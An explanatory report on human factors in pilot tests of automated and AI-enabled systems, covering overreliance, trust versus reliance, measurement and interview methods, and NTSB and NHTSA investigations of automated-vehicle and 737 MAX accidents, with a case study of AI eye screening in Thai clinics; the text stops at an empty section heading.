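# Human factors in pilot tests of automated and AI-enabled systems: which problems to look for and how to measure them

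## Pilot tests with real users and the problems they look for

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with technology, and of how to design and test technology with this in mind. The field developed around aircraft cockpits and control rooms. Its methods are now also used for driver assistance, medical decision aids, chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One method is the pilot test, a limited trial in which the intended users try a system in real or realistic work before general deployment. For example, an airline might have ordinary crews use a new autopilot mode in a simulator, or a hospital might have one clinic try new software for a month.

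Before a pilot test, developers have usually tested the system on its own by feeding it cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right. After release, the organisation monitors the system by collecting complaints and incidents and watching for a drop in accuracy. Monitoring finds many of the same human problems as a pilot test, but only after they have harmed patients or passengers. The US military separates developmental tests of young technology from operational tests of a maturing system, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of systems that contain AI.

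The order is less clear-cut in practice because software keeps changing. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for the US Air Force, says that users will always encounter some surprises in operation. It still recommends testing with users before each software update, particularly when the update changes what the display shows or how the system behaves.

Suppose a hospital wants to try out an AI tool for referral letters, in which family doctors ask a specialist to see a patient. The tool marks each letter urgent or routine. A nurse sees the letter and the mark, and makes the final decision. Twenty nurses each handle 100 letters, 2,000 in all, and the tool is right on 90% of them. To measure that accuracy, the hospital needs a ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each letter, established independently of both the nurse and the tool.

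### Why a good score alone is not enough

We can't tell from the tool's 90% score how often a nurse using it will be right, because a system's own score can be very different from the score of the people using it.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) identified relevant medical conditions far more often on their own than when people used them. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios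 directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of these users of naming a relevant condition. The chatbots made no detectable difference to how well participants chose what to do.

The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions between user and model. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's opening message left out part of what the model needed. Across the whole study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but many of those suggestions never reached the user's final answer. A developer who tests the model by pasting in the full scenario cannot detect either loss.

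Tests without real users did not reveal the problem either. The models' scores on medical exam questions, matched by topic to the scenarios, were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. Simulated patients, played by another language model, scored higher than people did, and their scores only weakly predicted the human results. The models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and a newer chatbot may well be better at drawing out missing symptoms, so the percentages will have dated. The reason to test with people still holds, because the user still has to describe the symptoms and then interpret the chatbot's reply.

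People using an AI system can outperform the system alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone scored 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%, yet people did better with either model than without, and people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. *ChatBench* (2025) compared the same two models on a set of test questions. The gap between them shrank from 25 percentage points to 9 when people were asking the questions, and to 5 when people first tried to answer on their own. A buyer who picks the tool with the best solo score may therefore be paying for a difference that mostly disappears when people use it.

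Still, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) describes one mechanism, double-counting. Suppose a nurse reads "chest pain" in a letter and leans towards urgent, and the tool marks the letter urgent because of the same two words. She treats the tool's answer as new evidence and becomes more confident, though it adds no new information. In the paper's model, when the nurse and the AI rely on much of the same information, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate because it gives her more evidence to count twice.

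Pilot tests also look for problems that arise from the workplace. The National Academies describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons discovered only in the field.

### Trust is not reliance

Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that they can depend on a system in an uncertain or risky situation. Reliance is the act of following the system's output or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and Pomales (2025) notes in *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* that people often confuse it with trust.

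Trust mostly seems not to predict reliance, so asking users about their trust, though easier, is probably no substitute for observing what they do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators performed four simulated flying tasks at the same time, each with automation that they could switch on. They filled in one questionnaire about trusting technology in general and another about trusting this automation. Neither score predicted how much they used it. The type of task predicted use, and so did workload, with aviators under more strain more often following a prompt to switch the automation on.

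Seventeen people is a small sample for a finding of no effect, but other papers report similar results. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation between the two across people was quite low on average. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who relied heavily on AI even though they called it shallow and bad at mathematics.

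By contrast, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that users were more likely to accept wrong recommendations when their trust was high. The findings may be compatible, because Patton and Wickens asked whether more trusting people depend on automation more, whereas *Adjust for Trust* compared users' trust ratings after each problem with their behaviour on the next one. A nurse who rates her trust in the tool 5 out of 5 may rely on it no more than a colleague who rates it 3, but a jump in her own rating during the afternoon could still mean that she is more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

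Teams running a pilot test hope to find that users' trust rises and falls with how well the system performs in the current conditions (calibrated trust), and that users follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong (appropriate reliance).

### What goes wrong

Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, or leaving it a task it cannot do. For example, the tool marks a letter describing a probable stroke as routine, and the nurse doesn't correct it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments with 3,132 participants. They chose hard questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and let people decline to answer. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for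 accuracy and penalties for errors helped only partly. Because the advice was wrong by design, the experiments measure how people respond to bad output, but not how often they will encounter it.

Automation bias and automation complacency both contribute to overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, as when the nurse reads the mark and skims the letter. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. A regular AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described it by saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

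Underreliance is the opposite error and means rejecting or not using the system when it is right. The chatbot users who left a relevant condition out of their answer, even though it was on the screen, made this error. Their mistake is understandable, because only 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, and users had to work out which ones.

Both errors come from a poor understanding of the system's limits. Users predict what a system will do from their mental model, which is their picture of how it works. The most important part of that model for safety is boundary awareness, which means knowing the conditions in which the system works well, works badly or is untested. This is difficult with AI because it does not fail in the ways people do. The National Academies mention a Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light, an error no driver would think to watch for because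 no human would make it.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. People lose it when the system works out of their sight. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background, and another who gave the agent its instructions, did something else and came back only to inspect the result. Neither would have seen the agent make a mistake partway through.

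Workload is how much mental effort, physical effort and time a task demands relative to what the person has available. Automation may not reduce workload, although its buyers tend to assume it will. For the aviators Ranes and colleagues tested, more use of automation went with better task scores but did not reduce the workload they reported. Perhaps supervising the automation took up the effort it saved. Too little workload is also a problem. A driver who only has to watch the car keep its lane on an empty motorway will struggle to stay alert.

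Controls can be hard to use. If nurses can accept the tool's mark with one click but need four clicks and a typed reason to change it, they will often accept it out of impatience, and the hospital will record this as agreement. The tool can also leave people with work that nobody planned for. For example, if the family doctors switch to a new letter template and the tool, which learned from the old one, starts making more mistakes, someone has to notice, but probably no one has been assigned to do so.

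Even people who use such tools every day can lack adequate training in how to check them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with a coding agent, participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at finding the agent's mistakes.

### Choosing what to test

Few pilot tests can measure all of this. The US Defense Department's April 2024 guidance on human systems integration (the engineering practice of designing around the people in a system) lists 13 concepts for testers to consider, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the things to test. Testers can draw up a shorter checklist, which is not the department's own, by asking what the system takes over from the person.

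| The system takes over | Example | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Observing: it gathers or filters information | Software that shows a nurse extracts from a long letter | Does the user notice when something important is missing? |
| Interpreting: it labels the information | A warning that the car is leaving its lane | Does the user look at the evidence or only at the label? |
| Deciding: it recommends or picks a course of action | A planner that proposes one route for approval | Does the user take good advice and reject bad advice? |
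| Acting: it carries out the action itself | Automatic lane keeping, or an agent that edits files | Does the user know what is going on, and can they step in quickly enough? |

Workload, controls, leftover work and training belong on the list in every row.

The referral tool interprets letters, and it comes close to making decisions too, because the label "urgent" moves a patient up the queue. The hospital should therefore look first for problems with overreliance, underreliance and boundary awareness. How quickly nurses can take over from the tool hardly matters. If the hospital let the tool book appointments by itself unless a nurse objected, its accuracy would still be 90%, but the nurses would have a different job, which the earlier pilot test didn't cover.

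*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) reports a simulation in which a vehicle had to cross mined terrain while a human or an AI judged drone footage of the road ahead and chose the route. The simulation varied the terrain, the size of the map, the density of the mines, and how the human and the AI divided the work. In one arrangement the human had to approve the AI's judgement, and in another the AI could override the human. The surroundings affected the results, but changing only the human's role, with the same technology, also changed them significantly. Some mixed arrangements performed outside the range between human-only and AI-only performance. The simulated humans were software rules, so the size of the effect among real people is still unknown.

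### Who should take part

The participants should be the people who will use the system, with their ordinary range of skill. The engineers who built it make poor stand-ins because they already know where it is weak, and a pilot test is meant to check whether users know this. Choosing only the most skilled users is a less obvious mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors in their coding agent's work, meaning that they deliberately inserted known wrong outputs to see whether users would catch them. Participants who rated themselves beginners in the programming language dealt with 17% of the planted errors, intermediate programmers with 39% and advanced ones with 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction is what one would expect. A company that ran its pilot test with its best programmers would overestimate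 how many errors its staff will catch.

The hospital's pilot should include night staff, new starters and nurses who dislike computers, in roughly their real proportions. Volunteers alone are not enough, since they are likely to be enthusiasts. Experts are still useful earlier, for finding faults in the tool, but their catch rate shouldn't be used to predict everyone else's.

### Three ways of measuring, joined at the task

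There are three kinds of evidence about users. Behavioural data cover what people do, including the decisions they record, the time they take and the errors they catch. Questionnaires collect ratings of trust, workload, confidence or ease of use. Interviews and observation reveal reasons, workarounds and surprises that the questionnaires didn't cover. Each kind can mislead by itself. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) studied people looking things up with AI models of three sizes. In most respects, users rated the better-performing models no higher than the smallest one, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

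The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues shows what a tester gains by combining families of measures. In it, 36 people each completed six programming tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Although participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, they failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence alone would have looked reassuring, and the problem is visible only when each rating is compared with the outcome of the same task.

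Joining the data also showed that participants' ratings of their own thoroughness could be useful. Participants who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others. But the 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough, on average, on the task where they caught it. As with trust, the researchers learned more by comparing each person with themselves at different moments, which they could not have done if the questionnaires had been anonymous or given only at the end.

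Interviews can also show why a lapse happened. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew they were not checking, and one called it a problem of discipline. Others realised only after something had gone wrong. A log would show the same quick approval in both cases, but they need different remedies.

The outcome has to be split by whether the system was right, because an overall figure can hide changes in opposite directions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares people's judgements of AI behaviour with and without an AI assistant. With one form of help, overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the assisting model got wrong and rose by 7 points on questions it got right. The comparison was observational, so the assistant may not account for all of the change.

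For the referral letters, the hospital needs one record per letter, with the correct answer, the tool's mark, the nurse's decision and the time she took. Questionnaire answers and interview notes should carry the same nurse code and, where possible, the number of the letter. A rating after every letter would interrupt the work too much, so the hospital might ask for one after every ten. If a nurse says in her interview that she always reads the whole letter, the hospital can look up how long she spent on the ones the tool got wrong.

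## What accident investigations show about people who supervise automation

After a serious transport accident, investigators compare logs, video and interviews covering the same moments, much as the hospital plans to do for its letters. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates such accidents. It looks for causes and recommends changes but does not assign legal blame. Several of its investigations concern people assigned to supervise an automated system and step in when it failed.

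### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had equipped the car, a Volvo, with an experimental system that did all the driving on a fixed route. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The crash is a key case for human factors in testing because the safety of the test depended on the operator's attention, which Uber hardly checked.

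The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
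| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts that the object will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places the object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
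| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never classified the pedestrian as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators encountered them on the job. Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms, and the operator got no alert when the delay began. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Uber therefore relied on the operator alone in the worst emergencies. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of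 the pedestrian's path, that braking avoided the collision in 17.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened one lap earlier on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator had about one second. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet logged no input from her at the time.

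She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had never been in trouble with the company and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. That autumn, Uber stopped putting a second person in the passenger seat to note anything unusual. It gave that job to the driver after installing a tablet that made note-taking easier. Having one person per car let Uber run more cars. The NTSB points out that the second person could also have spotted a hazard, and that a colleague's presence reminds the driver of her duties. Supervisors rarely watched the video from the inward-facing cameras, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.

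The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

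Uber could have looked for the problem before the crash by using the video it already had to measure, in a random sample of trips, how much of the time operators looked away from the road and for how long at a stretch. Comparing trips with one and two operators would have shown whether operators paid less attention when alone. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor.

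### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

Measuring attention helps only if the measure is good. Ford's BlueCruise system steers and controls speed hands-free on certain highways, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze. In early 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and three people died.

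The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and spent much longer looking at the centre screen. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the monitoring system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. It was designed to warn drivers after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. He received two warnings in the half-minute before the crash and cleared each with a glance. Two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

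In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking, was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and was probably using her phone. The driver monitor could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of them. The NTSB found overreliance in both crashes, but San Antonio is better evidence of it because alcohol and speed might have been enough to cause the Philadelphia crash in an ordinary car.

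Ford could have exposed the flaw by adding up how long each driver looked at the road over a longer window, such as 30 seconds, and comparing the total with the monitor's rating for the same period. It could also have had someone hold a phone upright in front of the windscreen to see whether a warning came, roughly as the NTSB did afterwards with a stand-in driver. A pilot test that measured attention by the monitor's own rating would have counted the San Antonio driver as a success.

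Testers could also have looked for a gap in boundary awareness by asking drivers whether the car would brake for a stopped vehicle at 70 mph. Ford designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it does not slow down for a vehicle its sensors have never registered as moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking in current cars to respond in conditions like these either. The owner's manual contains general warnings but does not mention the 65 mph limit.

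A Ford spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the equipment can work as designed and still let a driver stop supervising it.

### Too little time to step in

Even a supervisor who is watching the road may not be able to prevent a crash. In May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Avride, which tests self-driving cars in Texas and offers rides in some of them through Uber. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes 16 crashes in which Avride cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid something ahead. An operator was supervising from the driver's seat in every crash. The crashes caused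 property damage and one alleged minor injury.

When Avride filed a recall in August, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), it wrote that some sideways manoeuvres came with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. This is the company's account of its own operation, and it covers only some of the behaviours under investigation. If it is right, better attention would not have prevented the crashes that followed those manoeuvres.

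Neither document gives the number of times operators took over successfully, so the 16 crashes in NHTSA's opening document might be what was left after thousands of successful interventions, or after very few. Avride presumably has some idea of the number, because it went through its disengagement and near-miss records before the recall. The recall report also refers to 21 incidents rather than 16.

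A pilot test should compare two times: how long operators have between the first visible sign of a bad manoeuvre and the collision, and how long they need to notice the sign and take the wheel. Testers can get the first from near-miss recordings and the second from trials on a test track. If operators have one second and need two, they can't prevent the collision, however well trained they are. Avride has since restricted the manoeuvres in software and is adding a collision warning for operators.

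### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

A human supervisor can also cause a system that is acting correctly to make a mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children, as state law requires. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises such cars from a distance. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

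These facts come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that does not yet give a cause. It omits what the assistant could see and how long the assistant took to answer. It is too early to attribute the "No" to carelessness, because a poor camera angle could have led to the same answer.

Waymo could test for such errors by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' normal stream of requests. It should count the two kinds of mistake separately, because a wrong "yes" delays the car briefly, while a wrong "no" sends it past children. An assistant who is right 98% of the time overall might still miss one active school bus in five if such buses are rare among the requests. The same test works for any AI agent that pauses to ask a person for confirmation.

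### What Boeing's simulator tests left out

A test with real people can still miss the problem if the staged failure is simpler than the real one. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

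Boeing had examined this hazard with pilots in a simulator. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the testers moved the stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS controls, at the same speed and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see a wheel turning beside them and the nose dropping, and they felt the controls grow heavier. But the testers did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots experienced none of its other effects. In the real flights, while the crew were fighting the nose-down movement, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

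Boeing assumed, in line with Federal Aviation Administration guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it immediately. Partly on that basis, it classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determines how much protection the design must include. The crews of the two accident flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and neither did the crew who faced the same fault on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight. That captain switched off the electric control of the stabilizer, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

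The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. The evidence is therefore strong that the test differed from the real failure, but weaker on how much the extra alerts confused these crews.

A better test would have made the sensor fail, with all the resulting effects in the cockpit, without telling the pilots beforehand, and measured how long they took to start the right procedure. The hospital could repeat Boeing's mistake by testing staff with a single wrong mark in a quiet afternoon session. In real use, a new letter template could cause the referral tool to get dozens of marks wrong on a morning when family doctors are also phoning to complain.

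### Does "complacency" blame the operator?

In its Tempe report, the NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". One objection to the word "complacency" is that it blames the operator for something predictable. People are bad at watching for rare events, so an employer who has one person watch a car that almost never fails, at night, on the same loop, should expect her attention to drift. "Complacency" makes the drift sound like a flaw in her character, and so does a definition beginning with "self-satisfaction" that the NTSB quotes from a NASA report.

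The investigators see complacency as a consequence of automation that employers have to plan for. They also use the word as a neutral term for reduced monitoring, which laboratory experiments link to low failure rates. On this view, people supervise a system less well as it becomes more reliable, and the NTSB faulted Uber for not recognising the risk. In an added statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called people "notoriously poor monitors". He also described Uber's managers as complacent; they had removed the second person when everything was going well.

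None of the recommendations is about disciplining operators, which fits this answer. In two of them, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety plans from companies that test self-driving cars and to check that the plans include adequate monitoring of operators' engagement. In April 2026 the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed both as open, with an "unacceptable response" from NHTSA.

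I̶n my judgement this meets only part of the objection.

The official probable cause still begins with the operator's failure and lists the company's failures as contributing factors, so anyone who reads only the first sentence will blame her. Complacency also explains less of her behavior than it seems to. Her show was already streaming when the car reached the public road, and the NTSB describes her longest look away from the road as deliberate. Rules and supervision can deal with a deliberate choice, but a gradual loss of vigilance also affects people who are trying hard to watch.

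Landsberg linked her behaviour to the 73 earlier runs. Confirming that would require comparing her gaze on early and later runs, but the NTSB analysed only the last trip. Evaluators in a pilot test can make this comparison, and they can record where people look without first deciding whether to call them complacent.

### What case reports cannot show

Investigators start from a failure, so their reports cannot show how often such failures happen. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators on video breaking its phone rule, but it kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so the violation rate cannot be calculated. Crashes may also be undercounted. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

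Larger collections of crashes have the same gap. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,493 US crashes of vehicles whose self-driving system had been on within the 30 seconds before the crash. Among cars and other light vehicles, the share with no safety driver on board rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. Driverless cars were also covering many more miles, so this rise does not show that removing the driver is dangerous, and Espeland makes no safety claims. In another group of crashes, the safety driver had deliberately taken over before the impact. The collection leaves out takeovers that prevented a crash, because there was no crash to report.

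The crew of the earlier Indonesian flight coped with the same fault, and such cases are rarely recorded. Few people outside the airline would have heard of this one if the aircraft had not crashed on its next flight.

Hindsight also distorts judgments about what a driver should have noticed. Anyone reading the Tempe timeline already knows that the object was a pedestrian and that the car would hit her. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. But he was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. The NTSB partly allowed for hindsight by estimating the time available to the driver as a range, because even an attentive driver might not have looked towards the pedestrian while rounding the bend before the crash site. Testers can limit the effect of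 hindsight by writing down, before the first session, what a user could reasonably notice and how quickly.

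## Watching and interviewing users at work

Testers can list in advance what users should notice, but only for problems that somebody has already thought of. To find other problems, they watch people work and interview them about it.

Shadowing means following a user through an ordinary shift and noting what she does, including away from the screen. An observer sitting beside a nurse might see her print a letter because its attachment won't open, or phone the family doctor to ask what a sentence means. Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, point out that evaluators see such offline workarounds only if they plan to capture them. They also warn observers not to help. If an observer points to the right button, the data won't show whether the user could have found it alone. Work with real patients needs an exception for safety, which the team should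 agree on before the first visit.

In a think-aloud session, users say what is going through their minds as they work. The instructions can be short. For a test of an AI fact-checker, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked people to mention anything unclear or confusing and to talk through each decision as they made it, then interviewed them. In the traditional version, the moderator stays silent apart from an occasional "keep talking". According to *Talking About Thinking Aloud*, the most popular version is now one in which the moderator asks questions during the task, even though the questions change what people do. For example, if a nurse accepts an AI tool's mark on a letter and the moderator asks "Why did you accept that one?", the question suggests to her that the mark may be wrong, and she will read the next letter more carefully.

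Thinking aloud during a task doesn't suit all work. A pilot needs her voice for the radio, and having to describe the road might be all that keeps a person supervising a self-driving car alert. These users can work in silence and comment on a recording afterwards. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) reviews studies of both methods. Commenting afterwards leaves the task undisturbed, but people will have forgotten some of what they thought.

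A debriefing after a critical event concentrates on one moment, such as a near miss or a decision that the user reversed. The interviewer should hold it the same day if possible and first let the user tell the story without interruption. Then they put the events in order together, and the interviewer asks what the user could see at each turning point and what they expected the system to do next. The interviewer should show the log or the correct answer only after these questions, because people who know how a case ended tend to remember having suspected it. The log is still essential because people's accounts of their own attention can be wrong, as the Tempe operator's and the San Antonio driver's were.

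In a free-play session, users try the system without a script. The hospital might ask nurses to bring old letters, with the names removed, and find out what the tool is good for. Someone will probably paste in a phone message or a letter in Polish. Free play supplies cases that the developers would not have thought of, but it is a poor guide to ordinary use, because people trying a new tool are more curious and less busy than they will be in a month.

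### From notes to a ranked list

Observers come back with pages of notes and hours of recordings. The practitioners surveyed for *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* often felt torn between analysing sessions quickly and analysing them properly. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. During the session, write down the time, what the user did or said, and what the screen showed. Keep guesses about the reason in a separate column.
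2. Afterwards, cut the notes into single events, such as "10:42, opens the attachment in another program".
3. Group the events that seem to share a cause, and describe each group in one sentence that says who has trouble doing what, and with what result.
4. Have a second person group the same notes independently, then settle the differences.
5. Count how many users had the problem, out of those who had the chance to.
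6. Rate severity by the worst result that could plausibly follow and by whether anyone would notice in time. Sort by severity, and use the count only to break ties.

Teams in a hurry are likely to skip the fourth step, although it is the only check on whether a "problem" exists outside one observer's head. Suppose the hospital shadows eight nurses and ends up with four problems:

| Rank | Problem | Nurses affected | Worst plausible result | Noticed in time? |
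|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool ignores attachments, and the nurse doesn't open them | 1 of 8 | A patient with suspected cancer waits for months | Probably not |
| 2 | Changing a mark takes four clicks, so nurses leave it wrong and phone the clinic instead | 3 of 8 | The clinic misses the call and an urgent patient waits | Perhaps |
| 3 | The list of letters loses its place after a break, so nurses keep a copy on paper | 6 of 8 | Lost time | Yes |
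| 4 | The tool plays a sound for every new letter | 7 of 8 | Irritation | Yes |

Sorting by frequency would have produced exactly the opposite order.

### The eye clinics in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists when Google tested a tool there that checks eye photographs for the disease. Until then, nurses had emailed a specialist the photographs that looked normal, in batches covering several weeks, and usually waited another week or two for an answer. The tool could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, and it was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

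*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined how 11 clinics used such a system. Over eight months, the researchers visited regularly, interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. A separate study measured the tool's accuracy. The nurses hoped to learn from the tool, and several also wanted its results to back up their own readings, which doctors dismissed. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. A developer is unlikely to have put this need in a specification, but it might affect what a nurse does when the tool disagrees with her.

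The main trouble came from a safety feature that rejected photographs below a certain quality, since a blur or a dark patch can hide disease. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Every photograph also had to be uploaded. At one clinic with a slow connection, patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and the staff screened only ten in the first two hours.

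*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the procedure during the study. At first, every patient whose image the system refused was referred automatically. After the change, eye specialists reviewed those images alongside the patient's records. This spared some patients the trip but gave work back to the specialists, who were already scarce.

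The tool helped where conditions were good. Beede said one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with it. The National Academies' short account of the tool as unusable in the field therefore seems too harsh. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, an accuracy study in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020, reported 94.7% accuracy for disease that threatens sight. It also reported that 31.5% of patients were referred, a figure that combines people with signs of disease and people whose photographs the tool could not read. A health ministry with only those two numbers would not have known that some patients were travelling to another clinic because a room was badly lit.

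Google staff did the fieldwork, but they published findings that were awkward for Google, so there is little reason to suspect bias in the tool's favor. A current model may handle dark photographs better than this older one, but a clinic would still have to decide what happens to a patient when the tool returns no result.

### Twenty professionals and an AI agent

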